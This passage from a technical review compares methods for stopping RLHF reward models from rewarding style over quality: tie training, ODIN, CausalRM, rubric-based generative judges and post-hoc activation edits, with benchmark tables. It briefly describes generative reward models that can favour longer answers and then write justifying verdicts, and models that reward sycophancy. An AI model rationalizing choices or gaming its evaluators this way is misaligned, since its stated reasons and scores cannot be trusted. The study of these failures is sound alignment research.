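where N is the number of ordinary pairs and m_j is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. The factor g_j measures whether training on the tie would move the style weights in a direction that reduces reliance, allowing for how the rest of the model adjusts. A tie with a negative influence would increase reliance. Choosing the ties with the largest influence is optimal as long as their combined effect on the model is small.

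Calculating g_j for a language model takes a lot of compute, so the simpler method picks the ties with the largest absolute score differences. If style differences among the ties follow a suitable normal distribution, a tie's expected influence is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), where m is its score difference. A tie with a difference of 2 points would then have about 76 times the expected influence of one with a difference of 0.2.

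In linear simulations, the predicted influence of individual ties was within about 4% of the measured effect overall. The simpler selection method with 100 ties was as accurate on reversed data as random selection with about 300. In a simulated neural reward model, training on 500 selected ties worked better than training on 1,500 random ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a version of the hotel task and on a task with real text, in which the model had to prefer the safer of two answers. The safer answer usually had more emojis in training but fewer in the test. Each tie in the emoji task paired a safe answer with a copy of it without emojis. With 500 ties, the simpler method reached 92.1% on reversed hotel data, compared with 74.6% for random selection. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The more complex method did no better on either task.

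Selecting by score difference is riskier on ordinary data, where some supposed ties will differ in quality. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate ties are mistakes, and a good reward model scores the better answer 2 points higher in each. If style rarely changes scores by more than 1 point in the true ties, the 100 pairs with the largest differences will include all 50 mistakes. Training on them would teach the model to ignore real differences in quality. The experiments avoided this problem because the researchers constructed the ties themselves, but Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties at scale.

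### Faulty ties and features nobody named

Rewriting errors do more harm in tied pairs than in pairs where the rewritten answer is the rejected one. If GPT-4o drops a fact from a rejected answer, the label is still correct because that answer was already meant to lose. Dropping a fact from one answer in a tie teaches the reward model that the fact doesn't matter. Ties can also be made without rewriting, by borrowing answers from other prompts, but both answers are then irrelevant to the prompt, and the reward model must generalize from them to relevant ones.

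The LessWrong post suggests that tied pairs could also come from asking annotators to mark answers that are about equally good. According to the post, some companies seem to collect these judgements already but leave them out of training. Training on these ties works only if style doesn't influence the annotators. Suppose they unconsciously add 0.62 points for a list. They will then call an answer with a list and a plain answer equal when the plain one is better by 0.62 points, and training on that tie will push the reward model towards the same 0.62-point bonus rather than towards zero. A reply in the post's comments accepts that ties cannot take a model beyond the best available judgement of which answers are equal.

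The methods also differ in whether developers must know which features to correct. Bharadwaj et al. and Kim et al. wrote pairs for features they had named in advance. Tie training should, in theory, reduce the weight on any feature that differs between tied answers, including features nobody has noticed. This would be its main advantage over losing pairs, but the hotel and emoji experiments tested only features the researchers had deliberately varied.

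The best evidence on unnamed features comes from CROME. Its training pairs did not target the changes in wording, punctuation and irrelevant text that reWordBench tests. The following results are for a version in which a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, wrote the edits and the reward models compared two answers directly.

| | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.2% |
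| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 67.9% |
| Relative fall in accuracy | 25.6% | 21.6% | 20.3% |

RRM and CROME both lost less accuracy than ordinary training when the inputs changed. RRM achieved most of this extra robustness without needing rewriting or a list of features. CROME's further gain came mainly from its higher accuracy before the inputs changed.

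## Training designs that separate style from quality

Another approach leaves the preference pairs unchanged and trains the reward model to split its internal features for an answer into two parts, one that measures quality and one that holds everything else. Only the quality part determines the reward.

### ODIN: a separate output for length

An ordinary reward model ends in a single linear layer, called a head, that turns the language model's features into a score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two heads that share the same features. One outputs a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. Training minimises

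L = L_rank + λ_L · L_len + λ_O · L_orth.

The ranking term is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to the sum of the two scores:

L_rank = −log σ([r_Q(y⁺) + r_L(y⁺)] − [r_Q(y⁻) + r_L(y⁻)]).

Only the sum has to predict the annotators' choices, so either head could account for a preference for length. The length term assigns that preference to the length head:

L_len = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length).

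ρ is the correlation across the answers in a training batch, and the loss includes this term once for the chosen answers and once for the rejected ones. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with length. The last term, L_orth = |W_Q · W_L|, is the absolute dot product of the two heads' weight vectors, which is zero when the heads depend on orthogonal directions in the features. An all-zero quality head would also make this term zero, so the researchers normalise the weights to prevent this. After training, they discard the length head and use r_Q alone as the reward.

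The model was trained on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-rated conversations. On test data, the quality score had a correlation of −0.03 with answer length. Its accuracy was 69.2%, about one percentage point below an ordinary reward model's. The table divides the test pairs by which answer was longer.

| Reward model | Accuracy when chosen answer is longer | Accuracy when rejected answer is longer |
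|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without L_orth | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

ODIN's quality score still tends to be higher for longer answers. Annotators chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so ODIN scores the longer answer higher in 0.66 × 82.4% + 0.34 × 54.6% = 73% of them, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. If the score were unrelated to length among answers to the same prompt, the figure would be about 50%. The likely cause is that each batch mixes answers to many prompts, so the length term removes the correlation across the whole batch, which can be zero even when the correlation within each prompt is high.

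Chen, Zhu and colleagues then trained many policies from Vicuna-7B, using two reinforcement learning algorithms and a range of settings. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Vicuna's on 300 prompts. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, the researchers compared each method's best results at a given average length. At 210 tokens or more (Vicuna averaged 220), ODIN's best policies scored higher than the best policies trained on the ordinary reward model, even though the latter came from a larger search that included length penalties and limits on the reward.

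Eight college students also compared answers from policies matched for average length. They preferred the answers from ODIN's policies, and the margin was wider at greater lengths. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ODIN's policies scored about 34.6%, compared with about 33.8% for the ordinary model's policies and 32.7% for Vicuna.

The benefit did not appear in Kim and colleagues' later comparison, which used a smaller reward model. In that comparison, the policy trained on ODIN did worse than the starting policy.

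### Limiting the information behind the score

ODIN works only on a feature that developers name in advance. The method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also needs named features, because it reduces how much the reward model's outputs reveal about specified attributes such as length. InfoRM, an earlier method by Miao and colleagues, applies information theory without naming any. It uses an information bottleneck, in which an encoder compresses the language model's features h into a smaller, noisy code z, and the score depends only on z. Training aims to maximise

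I(z; preference) − λ · I(h; z).

The mutual information I(a; b) measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. The objective therefore rewards a code for predicting annotators' choices and penalises it for any information it retains about the answer.

Neither quantity can be calculated exactly for a large model, so training uses bounds. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, derive both. Up to a constant, the usual Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is a lower bound on how much the code reveals about the preference. The KL divergence between the code's distribution and a standard normal distribution is an upper bound on how much it retains about the answer. For a coordinate of the code with mean μ and variance s², this divergence is

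½ · (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

A coordinate with μ = 0 and s² = 1 is pure noise and adds nothing to the penalty. One with μ = 2 and s² = 0.25 adds 2.3 units.

The bottleneck removes information that does not help predict annotators' choices, so it can keep information unrelated to quality if those choices depend on it. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 65% of the time. Knowing which answer is longer then improves the average log-likelihood by 0.046 per pair. With λ = 0.001, a value Yang and colleagues use in their own method, training favors keeping length in the code as long as this adds less than 46 units per pair to the penalty before it is multiplied by λ. Raising λ to 0.1 lowers that limit to 0.46, but it also makes the model more likely to lose subtle evidence of correctness.

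### CausalRM: splitting the code in two

Yang and colleagues' own method, CausalRM, gives the encoder two codes. The reward depends only on z_c, a code of 128 numbers meant to hold the causes of human preference. A second code of 512 numbers, z_n, is meant to hold irrelevant properties such as length. The training loss is

L = L_pref + λ₁ · KL(z_c) + λ₂ · KL(z_n) + λ₃ · L_rec − λ₄ · L_adv.

L_pref is the Bradley–Terry loss for scores computed from z_c, and the two KL terms are bottleneck penalties like those described above. L_rec measures how badly a decoder reconstructs the original features from the two codes together, so it discourages the encoder from dropping information from both codes.

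L_adv is the loss of an additional head, the adversary, which learns to predict annotators' choices from z_n. Training updates the adversary's weights to reduce L_adv and the encoder's weights to increase it. A gradient reversal layer does this by passing z_n to the adversary unchanged and flipping the sign of the gradient that returns to the encoder. The encoder therefore learns to remove from z_n any information that predicts the choices.

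This mechanism does not directly keep style out of z_c, the part that determines the reward. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, length predicts their choices, so the adversary's loss pushes length out of z_n. The reconstruction loss then favours storing length in z_c. Only the bottleneck penalty pushes it out of z_c, and that penalty is weak for a feature that predicts the choices well.

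In experiments, however, CausalRM was the least sensitive of the models to length and to a planted phrase. Yang and colleagues grouped correct maths solutions by length and compared the groups' average normalised scores. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.14 for a version without the second code. The uncorrected models' scores mostly fell with length, so their bias was against long solutions. This test has the same weakness as a pooled correlation, because the groups contain solutions to different problems and scores are comparable only within a problem.

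Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset, then trained reward models on the result. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the chosen one 94% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that fitted this pattern exactly would add ln 16 (2.77) points to an answer's score for containing the phrase. In the test data, each answer had a 30% chance of containing the phrase, whether chosen or rejected.

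| Reward model | Maths, no phrase | Dialogue with phrase, same source | Dialogue with phrase, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| ODIN | 68.8% | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

Adding the phrase lowered the ordinary model's score by 11.4 points, InfoRM's by 4.0 and CausalRM's by 1.7, compared with training and testing on clean dialogue from the same source. If the ordinary model had always followed the phrase but kept its other judgements the same, its score would have fallen by only about 8.7 points, so it must also have learned less about the answers themselves from the contaminated data. The test measures resistance to a fixed opening. Yang and colleagues call it a test of sycophancy, but the phrase doesn't express agreement with the user's opinions, so a model that passes might still reward flattery.

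It is unclear why CausalRM works. Removing the penalty on z_c lowered accuracy on the contaminated dialogue by only 0.5 points. Removing the adversary lowered it by 3.3 points and removing the penalty on z_n lowered it by 6.7, although neither component acts directly on the code that determines the reward. The effect of splitting the code is also uncertain. The version without a second code has the same results as InfoRM in every test, which suggests that both sets of results come from the same model. InfoRM used a penalty of 0.1 and CausalRM used 0.001, so the comparison may reflect the weaker penalty as well as the split.

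Yang and colleagues found better evidence that CausalRM responds to substance by changing only the final answer of maths solutions. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, CausalRM's score fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary model and 29% for InfoRM. When they replaced a wrong answer with the correct one, the scores rose in 87%, 64% and 28% of cases, respectively. Both edits make the final answer contradict the steps before it. A model that rewarded only consistency would lower its score each time, so CausalRM's increases suggest that it also rewards correct answers.

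Yang and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies on maths. The starting policy solved 66.9% of the test problems from the same source. Training with the ordinary reward model raised this to 67.8%, and training with CausalRM raised it to 74.0%. With InfoRM it fell to 48.0%, largely because the policy often stopped before giving a final answer in the required format. In dialogue, a language-model judge preferred the CausalRM policy's answers in 55% of comparisons and the ordinary reward model's in 12%. These win rates do not control for length, so they do not establish why the judge preferred the CausalRM policy's answers.

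### When style and quality predict the same choices

All these designs assume that preference data contain enough information to separate style from quality. A two-feature example shows what can go wrong. Let ℓ be an answer's length in standard deviations from the average, and let e be everything annotators value that is unrelated to length. Suppose annotators' choices follow the total e + 0.5ℓ.

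Suppose annotators' choices follow e + 0.5ℓ, where ℓ is response length and e is uncorrelated with it. ODIN can then satisfy its ranking and length terms perfectly by setting the quality score r_Q to e and the length score r_L to 0.5ℓ. Discarding the length head leaves only e. This is the right correction if annotators simply liked long answers, but the 0.5ℓ may instead represent useful content, such as steps that a shorter recipe leaves out.

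| Recipe | Length ℓ | Other merits e | True quality if length adds useful steps | ODIN's quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Missing a step | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The complete recipe is better, but ODIN's score ranks it lower. Such errors can be common. If quality and length are jointly normal with correlation c, removing everything that varies with length from a perfect quality score reverses the ranking of a random pair with probability arcsin(c)/π. At c = 0.5, one pair in six would be ranked wrongly.

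Annotators make the same choices in both cases, so a loss computed only from those choices and the answers' lengths can't distinguish the two cases. Balancing the training data has the same limitation. A developer needs outside information, such as pairs of answers in which one is a copy of the other with padding but no new content.

CausalRM leaves the features unnamed but has the same problem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separability is a foundational assumption of their method. Their proof that the causes of preference can be recovered requires data from varied environments in which style changes while the relationship between quality and reward stays the same. It also requires the learned code to have the same distribution in every environment, which training doesn't enforce because CausalRM's loss does not compare environments. Finally, the proof assumes that style has no effect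 on the reward once quality is fixed. If annotators like lists for their own sake, lists are a real cause of their choices, and a method that recovered those causes perfectly would keep the preference for lists.

### Generative reward models

Some generative reward models apply a rubric, a list of criteria for the task, as they reason towards a verdict. Writing out the reasons might expose errors that direct scoring misses, but the reasons could also just justify a choice based on style.

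Wu and colleagues' model allows a controlled test because the same network can either reason first or answer immediately. The table shows its and other models' results on RM-Bench, with the style bonus again estimated from easy and hard accuracy.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, score only | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.66 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B, generative | 91.7% | 87.3% | 76.1% | 0.34 |
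| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-14B, generative | 89.5% | 85.4% | 76.7% | 0.26 |
| EvalPlanner-Llama-3.3-70B, generative | 81.1% | 80.8% | 84.3% | −0.06 |
| Wu and colleagues' 8B model, immediate answer | 79.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% | −0.04 |
| Wu and colleagues' 8B model, with reasoning | 89.5% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 0.05 |

Reasoning made Wu and colleagues' model better at recognising correct answers but did not reduce its reliance on style, which was already almost absent when the model judged without reasoning. The gain was smallest on hard pairs, where a reduced style bonus would have helped most. Even without reasoning, this model sees both answers together and picks one, whereas an ordinary reward model scores each answer separately. The side-by-side comparison may explain the low reliance on style, but so could differences in training data. The other generative models range from a moderate style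 bonus to a slight penalty, so writing an evaluation does not guarantee that a model will ignore style.

Reasoning also introduced errors. On RM-Bench it corrected 952 of the 8B model's immediate judgements but turned 331 correct ones into mistakes. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objective answers, it corrected 180 judgements and made 127 correct ones wrong.

A model can also choose the better answer but give poor reasons. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained models to write criteria for each pair of answers, give a verdict on each criterion and then choose the better answer. They warn that a model rewarded only for its final choice can pick the longer answer and then write verdicts to support it. They tested the written evaluations by comparing them with references based on detailed human feedback.

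| Training | Final choice correct | Criteria match reference | Verdicts on matched criteria correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example evaluations | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Then reinforcement on final choice only | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| Then reinforcement on criteria and verdicts as well | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

Rewarding the reward model only for its final choice improved that choice but made its reasons worse. The full method, STEP-GRM, adds two kinds of supervision. During training, a high-quality reference rubric guides the criteria the reward model writes. A separate model also judges the two answers on each criterion, without seeing the final choice or the other criteria, and the reward model is rewarded for agreeing with those judgments.

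However, better reasons are not evidence that a model relies less on style. Rewarding only the final choice gave a 4-billion-parameter model an average RM-Bench accuracy of 73.2%, and the full method raised it only to 74.0%. Chen, Zhao and colleagues don't report easy and hard pairs separately, so a change in the style bonus would not show in their results.

They also used the reward models to choose preference pairs for training a policy, and compared its answers with a baseline's on AlpacaEval. With the 8B version of STEP-GRM, the policy's win rate rose from 33.5% to 47.7%, but its length-controlled win rate rose only from 36.2% to 42.1%. Controlling for length therefore removes more than half of the gain, though they interpret the length-controlled increase as evidence that the improvement reflects quality rather than length. With a Skywork reward model that outputs only a score, the policy's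 length-controlled win rate was 41.5%, 0.6 points lower than with STEP-GRM.

Rubrics can make a language model less accurate as a judge. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges with and without a rubric written for each prompt.

| Judge | Author of rubric | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50.6% | 78.0% |
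| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.0% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 68.3% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.7% | 88.0% |

Qwen3-8B's average did not change with the stronger model's rubrics, but on RewardBench 2 its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 41.1% on following precise instructions and fell from 69.6% to 53.4% on safety.

Yue and colleagues had a language model classify the failures that occurred with Qwen3-8B's own rubrics. Missing criteria accounted for 34% of them and misaligned or rigid criteria for 24%. Yue and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to writing the rubric before seeing the answers. Such a rubric can omit the difference that matters or overweight superficial requirements. A rubric that demands a certain format could turn a preference for style into an explicit rule, but the experiment measured only overall accuracy, not reliance on style.

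Guidance that developers write once for each type of task and test on labelled examples worked much better. Yue and colleagues had a language model propose several evaluation procedures, then kept the one that performed best on 100 cases from the same part of the benchmark. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the remaining RewardBench 2 cases from 57.0% to 70.5%. Some of the gain may come from learning the benchmark's labelling conventions, especially on safety, where accuracy rose from 69.6% to 93.3%.

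## Correcting a reward model after training

Developers can also correct a trained reward model without retraining it. They can adjust its scores, change its internal activations while it processes an answer, or edit the last layer, which turns the activations into a score. These corrections are useful for published reward models, whose users often lack the data or computing power to retrain them.

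### A fixed length penalty

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every character:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − α · |y|,

where |y| is the number of characters in the answer. A common choice is α = 0.001, so 1,000 characters cost one point.

The effect of a one-point length penalty depends on how widely a reward model's scores spread. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) had two reward models pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts. The best answer was longer than the worst in 63% of cases for FsfairX and 55% for GRM-Gemma2-2B. With the penalty, these figures fell to 41% for FsfairX and 26% for GRM-Gemma2-2B, whose slight preference for long answers became a strong preference for short ones.

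### Calibration against answers of similar length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimated the correction from the reward model's own scores. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward r* and a bias b that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(|y|).

To estimate the bias at a given length, they compute m(|y|), the score the reward model typically gives to answers of about that length, and subtract it:

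r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − m(|y|).

A simple version of m averages the scores of all answers whose lengths are within a set distance of a given length. The main version uses locally weighted regression, which fits a separate line around each length and gives the most weight to the answers closest to that length.

In this invented example, a reward model scores three answers to one prompt.

| Length (characters) | Score | After fixed penalty | Typical score at that length | Calibrated score |
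|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1,200 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 2,400 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The fixed penalty reverses the original ranking. Calibration keeps the longest answer first, because it scores 0.8 points more than a typical answer of its length, but moves the shortest answer above the middle one. If all the scores were ten times larger, calibration would still produce this new ranking, but the fixed penalty would leave the original ranking unchanged.

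The method assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If longer answers tend to be more complete, it has the same weakness as balancing the training data, and the new ranking, which puts the shortest answer above the middle one, may be wrong. The typical score is also computed from answers to different prompts, so calibration can remove the correlation between score and length across all answers without removing it among answers to the same prompt, as Fein and colleagues found.

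Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models. On RewardBench, the average absolute correlation between length and score was 0.29 without correction, 0.21 with the fixed penalty and 0.02 with calibration. The near-zero value is unsurprising because they fitted the regression to the same 5,970 answers. The average accuracy gain of 3.11 points reported in the abstract comes from a variant that applies the fixed penalty before calibrating. The approach also works for other features that a program can count. For example, calibrating for Markdown formatting instead of length raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

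They also used calibrated scores to choose preference pairs for training policies with DPO. Compared with the original scores, calibration raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B. The fixed penalty achieved most of this gain. In one Llama 3 run, the win rate was 41.0% with the original scores, 48.4% with the penalty and 50.5% with calibration. In a similar comparison, Shinoda and colleagues later found a smaller gain from calibrating FsfairX, 5.3 points for each policy.

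### Removing a direction from the activations

A reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers, its final activations h, and computes the score from them. Fein and colleagues looked for the combination of these numbers that represents a style feature and removed it. They took activations for answers with the feature and for answers without it, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction of the feature:

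p = (mean of h with the feature − mean of h without it) / (length of this difference).

Null-space projection then subtracts the part of h that lies along p:

h′ = h − α · (p · h) · p.

With α = 1, nothing along p remains. The reward model's last layer scores h′ in place of h. If that layer is linear, with r = w · h + b, the corrected score is

r′ = r − α · (w · p) · (p · h).

The correction resembles a length penalty, with p · h as the amount of the feature and w · p as the points the model awards per unit. If the model penalises the feature, w · p is negative and the correction adds points. The same method can therefore correct models that favour long answers and models that penalise them.

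Removing the wrong direction can also reduce the model's sensitivity to correctness. Suppose h, the input to the last layer, consists of just two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, and the last layer gives them weights of 1 and 0.5. Removing the direction (0, 1) leaves weights of 1 and 0, as intended. But if the long answers used to find the direction were also correct more often, the direction might be (0.6, 0.8). Removing it would leave weights of 0.4 and −0.3, so the model would lose more than half of its sensitivity to correctness and begin to penalise length.

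Fein and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing verbose and concise solutions to the same maths problems, all with the correct final answer. In the four newer reward models they tested, removing the length direction raised accuracy on verbose solutions by 2 to 19 points and changed accuracy on concise ones by less than 1 point. Removing a direction for hedging worked even better. Before the correction, a hedge lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Afterwards, it changed no model's average accuracy by more than 4 points.

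Accuracy on RewardBench 2 averaged 70.1% before any correction, 69.3% after removing the length direction, 70.1% after removing the hedging direction, and 69.3% after removing all the directions together. Fein and colleagues describe the corrected models as statistically non-inferior, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points. They report that about 5 points separated the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard, so a model could fall from first place to fifth and still pass. The observed losses were much smaller.

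In best-of-64 selection on 512 AlpacaEval prompts, the correction lowered the average within-prompt correlation between length and reward, in absolute value, from 0.10 to 0.04, and raised the length-controlled win rate of the selected answers for four of the five reward models. The researchers built a new length direction for this test from 293 other AlpacaEval prompts, so the result doesn't show that a direction found in maths solutions works for open-ended requests.

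On GSM8K, the average correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected solutions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The correlation moved towards zero in all five models.

The amount of a direction removed can matter as much as the choice of direction. Fein and colleagues varied this amount, α, in the test with labels of low, medium and high confidence. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the correlation between the preferred label and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, α = 0.5 barely changed the initial correlation of 0.35, and α = 1 reduced it to 0.13. In that model, the direction evidently encoded useful information about correctness as well as a preference for confident labels.

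The method did not work for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues could not make the reward models endorse fewer wrong suggestions without also making them endorse fewer correct ones, or causing other losses. They conclude that the models represent harmful and useful agreement along the same direction, so a correction that removes a single direction can't reduce one without reducing the other.

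### CIRM: fixing the activity of selected neurons

Shinoda and colleagues propose CIRM (Causal Intervention for Reward Models), a method that acts on individual neurons throughout the reward model. It covers five features that a program can count: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and the share of an answer's words that also appear in the prompt. For each feature, they computed the correlation between its amount and each neuron's activity across 500 RewardBench examples, then selected the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations.

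When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM sets each selected neuron to its median activity in those examples. If m stands for the activity of these neurons and m* for the medians, the difference between two answers' scores becomes

r(A, m*) − r(B, m*).

The selected neurons now have the same values for both answers, so they can't pass on a difference in style. The correction affected 1.7% of the neurons in GRM-Gemma2-2B and fewer than 0.1% in FsfairX. To decide how many neurons to fix for each feature, the researchers tried 100 combinations and compared the results on the 500 preference-labeled examples.

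Shinoda and colleagues used RM-Bench to compare CIRM with the fixed penalty and with Huang and colleagues' calibration. The last column adds the style bonus, estimated from easy and hard accuracy as before.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2-2B, uncorrected | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 0.61 |
| With fixed penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 0.48 |
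| With calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 0.04 |
| With CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 0.57 |
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 0.60 |
| With fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 0.34 |
| With calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −0.30 |
| With CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 0.62 |

Both length corrections raised hard accuracy and lowered easy accuracy. Easy accuracy normally falls when a correction removes the style bonus, but Shinoda and colleagues treat this trade-off as a fault that CIRM avoids. CIRM kept easy accuracy high mainly because it left the style bonus almost unchanged. Calibrated GRM is close to the ideal because its accuracy is almost the same on all three kinds of pair. Calibration overcorrected FsfairX, which then penalized elaborate style.

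CIRM also failed to correct for paragraph breaks, one of its target features, and left both GRM and FsfairX favouring them slightly more than before. Among RewardBench pairs in which the better answer had fewer breaks, GRM's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.6% and FsfairX's from 75.6% to 74.9%. Accuracy rose slightly when the better answer had more breaks. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the corrections for different features interfere with one another.

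Policies trained with DPO on pairs chosen by the corrected models had length-controlled win rates 0.4 to 4.4 points higher than those trained with the uncorrected models. A weaker preference for length can't explain FsfairX's gains of 1.7 and 2.4 points, because the model scored the longer answer higher in 63.4% of pairs after correction, compared with 63.2% before.

### SteerRM: switching off formatting features

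A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so fixing its activity can remove useful information along with style. A sparse autoencoder offers a finer division. It is a network that translates activations h into a long list of features f, of which only a few are active at once, and then reconstructs h from them. Its training minimises

‖h − Dec(f)‖² + λ · ‖f‖₁,

where Dec(f) is the reconstruction and the second term keeps most features at zero. Researchers have published sparse autoencoders for several open language models, and many individual features have a recognisable meaning.

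*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used such autoencoders to find features that respond to Markdown. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 formatted answers, then made a plain copy of each by removing only the formatting. For each feature, the researchers averaged how much more active it was in the formatted version than in the plain one, and divided this by a measure of how much the difference varied between pairs. They kept the ten features with the highest values. Most of the top candidates were in the first few layers of the reward model, and one responded to the asterisks that mark bold type.

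At scoring time, SteerRM sets these ten features to zero, reconstructs the activations and passes them to the next layer. Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose by an average of 7.3 points, easy accuracy fell by 5.1 and normal accuracy fell by about 1. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, SteerRM reduced the estimated style bonus by about a third, from 0.64 to 0.41 standard deviations, with little loss in the model's ability to judge correctness.

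Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder correction, which subtracted the average difference in activations between formatted and plain answers at each layer. Average accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, and they conclude that an effective correction requires sparse features. The experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because the crude method subtracts the same vector from every answer, including plain ones with no formatting to remove. Null-space projection, which subtracts an amount that depends on the answer, left general accuracy almost intact.

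Features found in one reward model can have too strong an effect in another. When the researchers applied features from the Skywork model to Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. The corrected model penalised formatting and was worse at recognising correct answers. Correcting the Tulu model with its own features had lowered normal accuracy by only 0.2 points.

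The method also requires a sparse autoencoder for the language model underlying the reward model. The available ones came from the base version of Llama, and beyond the tenth layer they no longer reconstructed the reward models' activations well. This limitation matters less for Markdown, which shows up in early layers, than it might for a feature such as flattery. Sun and colleagues tested one feature other than formatting, which was politeness. Adding polite phrases to rejected answers lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and SteerRM raised it to 66.0%.

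### BiasReducer: choosing corrections for each dataset

All these methods correct for features chosen beforehand. BiasReducer, by Liu and colleagues, prepares corrections for seven attributes and then picks the ones that matter for a given set of answers. The attributes are length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

The method first learns to detect the attributes. An encoder similar to a sparse autoencoder summarises the difference in activations between the two answers in a preference pair as a list of numbers, including one for each attribute. Training on 53,678 pairs makes the number for length follow the difference in word count. For most attributes, the encoder also learns from rewritten answers which way the number should move, for instance when a language model lengthens or shortens a text. An extra number absorbs changes common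 to all rewrites, so that they don't count as part of an attribute.

BiasReducer then edits only the weights w of the last layer. Let z be the number for one attribute and C the covariance between z and the activations h across the training answers. The edited weights are

w′ = w − λ · [(w · C) / (C · C)] · C.

At λ = 1, the score no longer varies linearly with z. For a linear last layer, removing a direction from the weights has the same effect on the score as removing it from the activations, so this is null-space projection with a different way of finding the direction. How the direction is found affects the results. When Liu and colleagues replaced C with the direction that the matching decoder uses to turn an attribute's number back into activations, the average gains on their three benchmarks were only about half a point.

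Each attribute has its own λ, chosen to change the scores as much as possible without lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs by more than 2 points. For a new dataset, the program ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with each one and, separately, by how much each edit would change the scores. It then adds the two ranks and selects the attributes with the best totals. This requires answers and their scores but no preference labels. In one test, using 100 examples per subset led to the same selection as using the full set in 89% of trials.

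A single-edit version applies only the top-ranked correction, and a combined version applies up to four. The table shows average accuracy across five reward models. One baseline fine-tunes each model on extra pairs made with the RRM procedure, and the other fine-tunes each model on rewritten answers.

| Benchmark | Original | RRM-based | Rewritten answers | Single edit | Combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
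| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | +4.2 | +2.0 | +6.2 | +8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | +4.8 | +4.2 | +15.7 | +18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | +4.6 | +3.5 | +6.0 | +6.9 |

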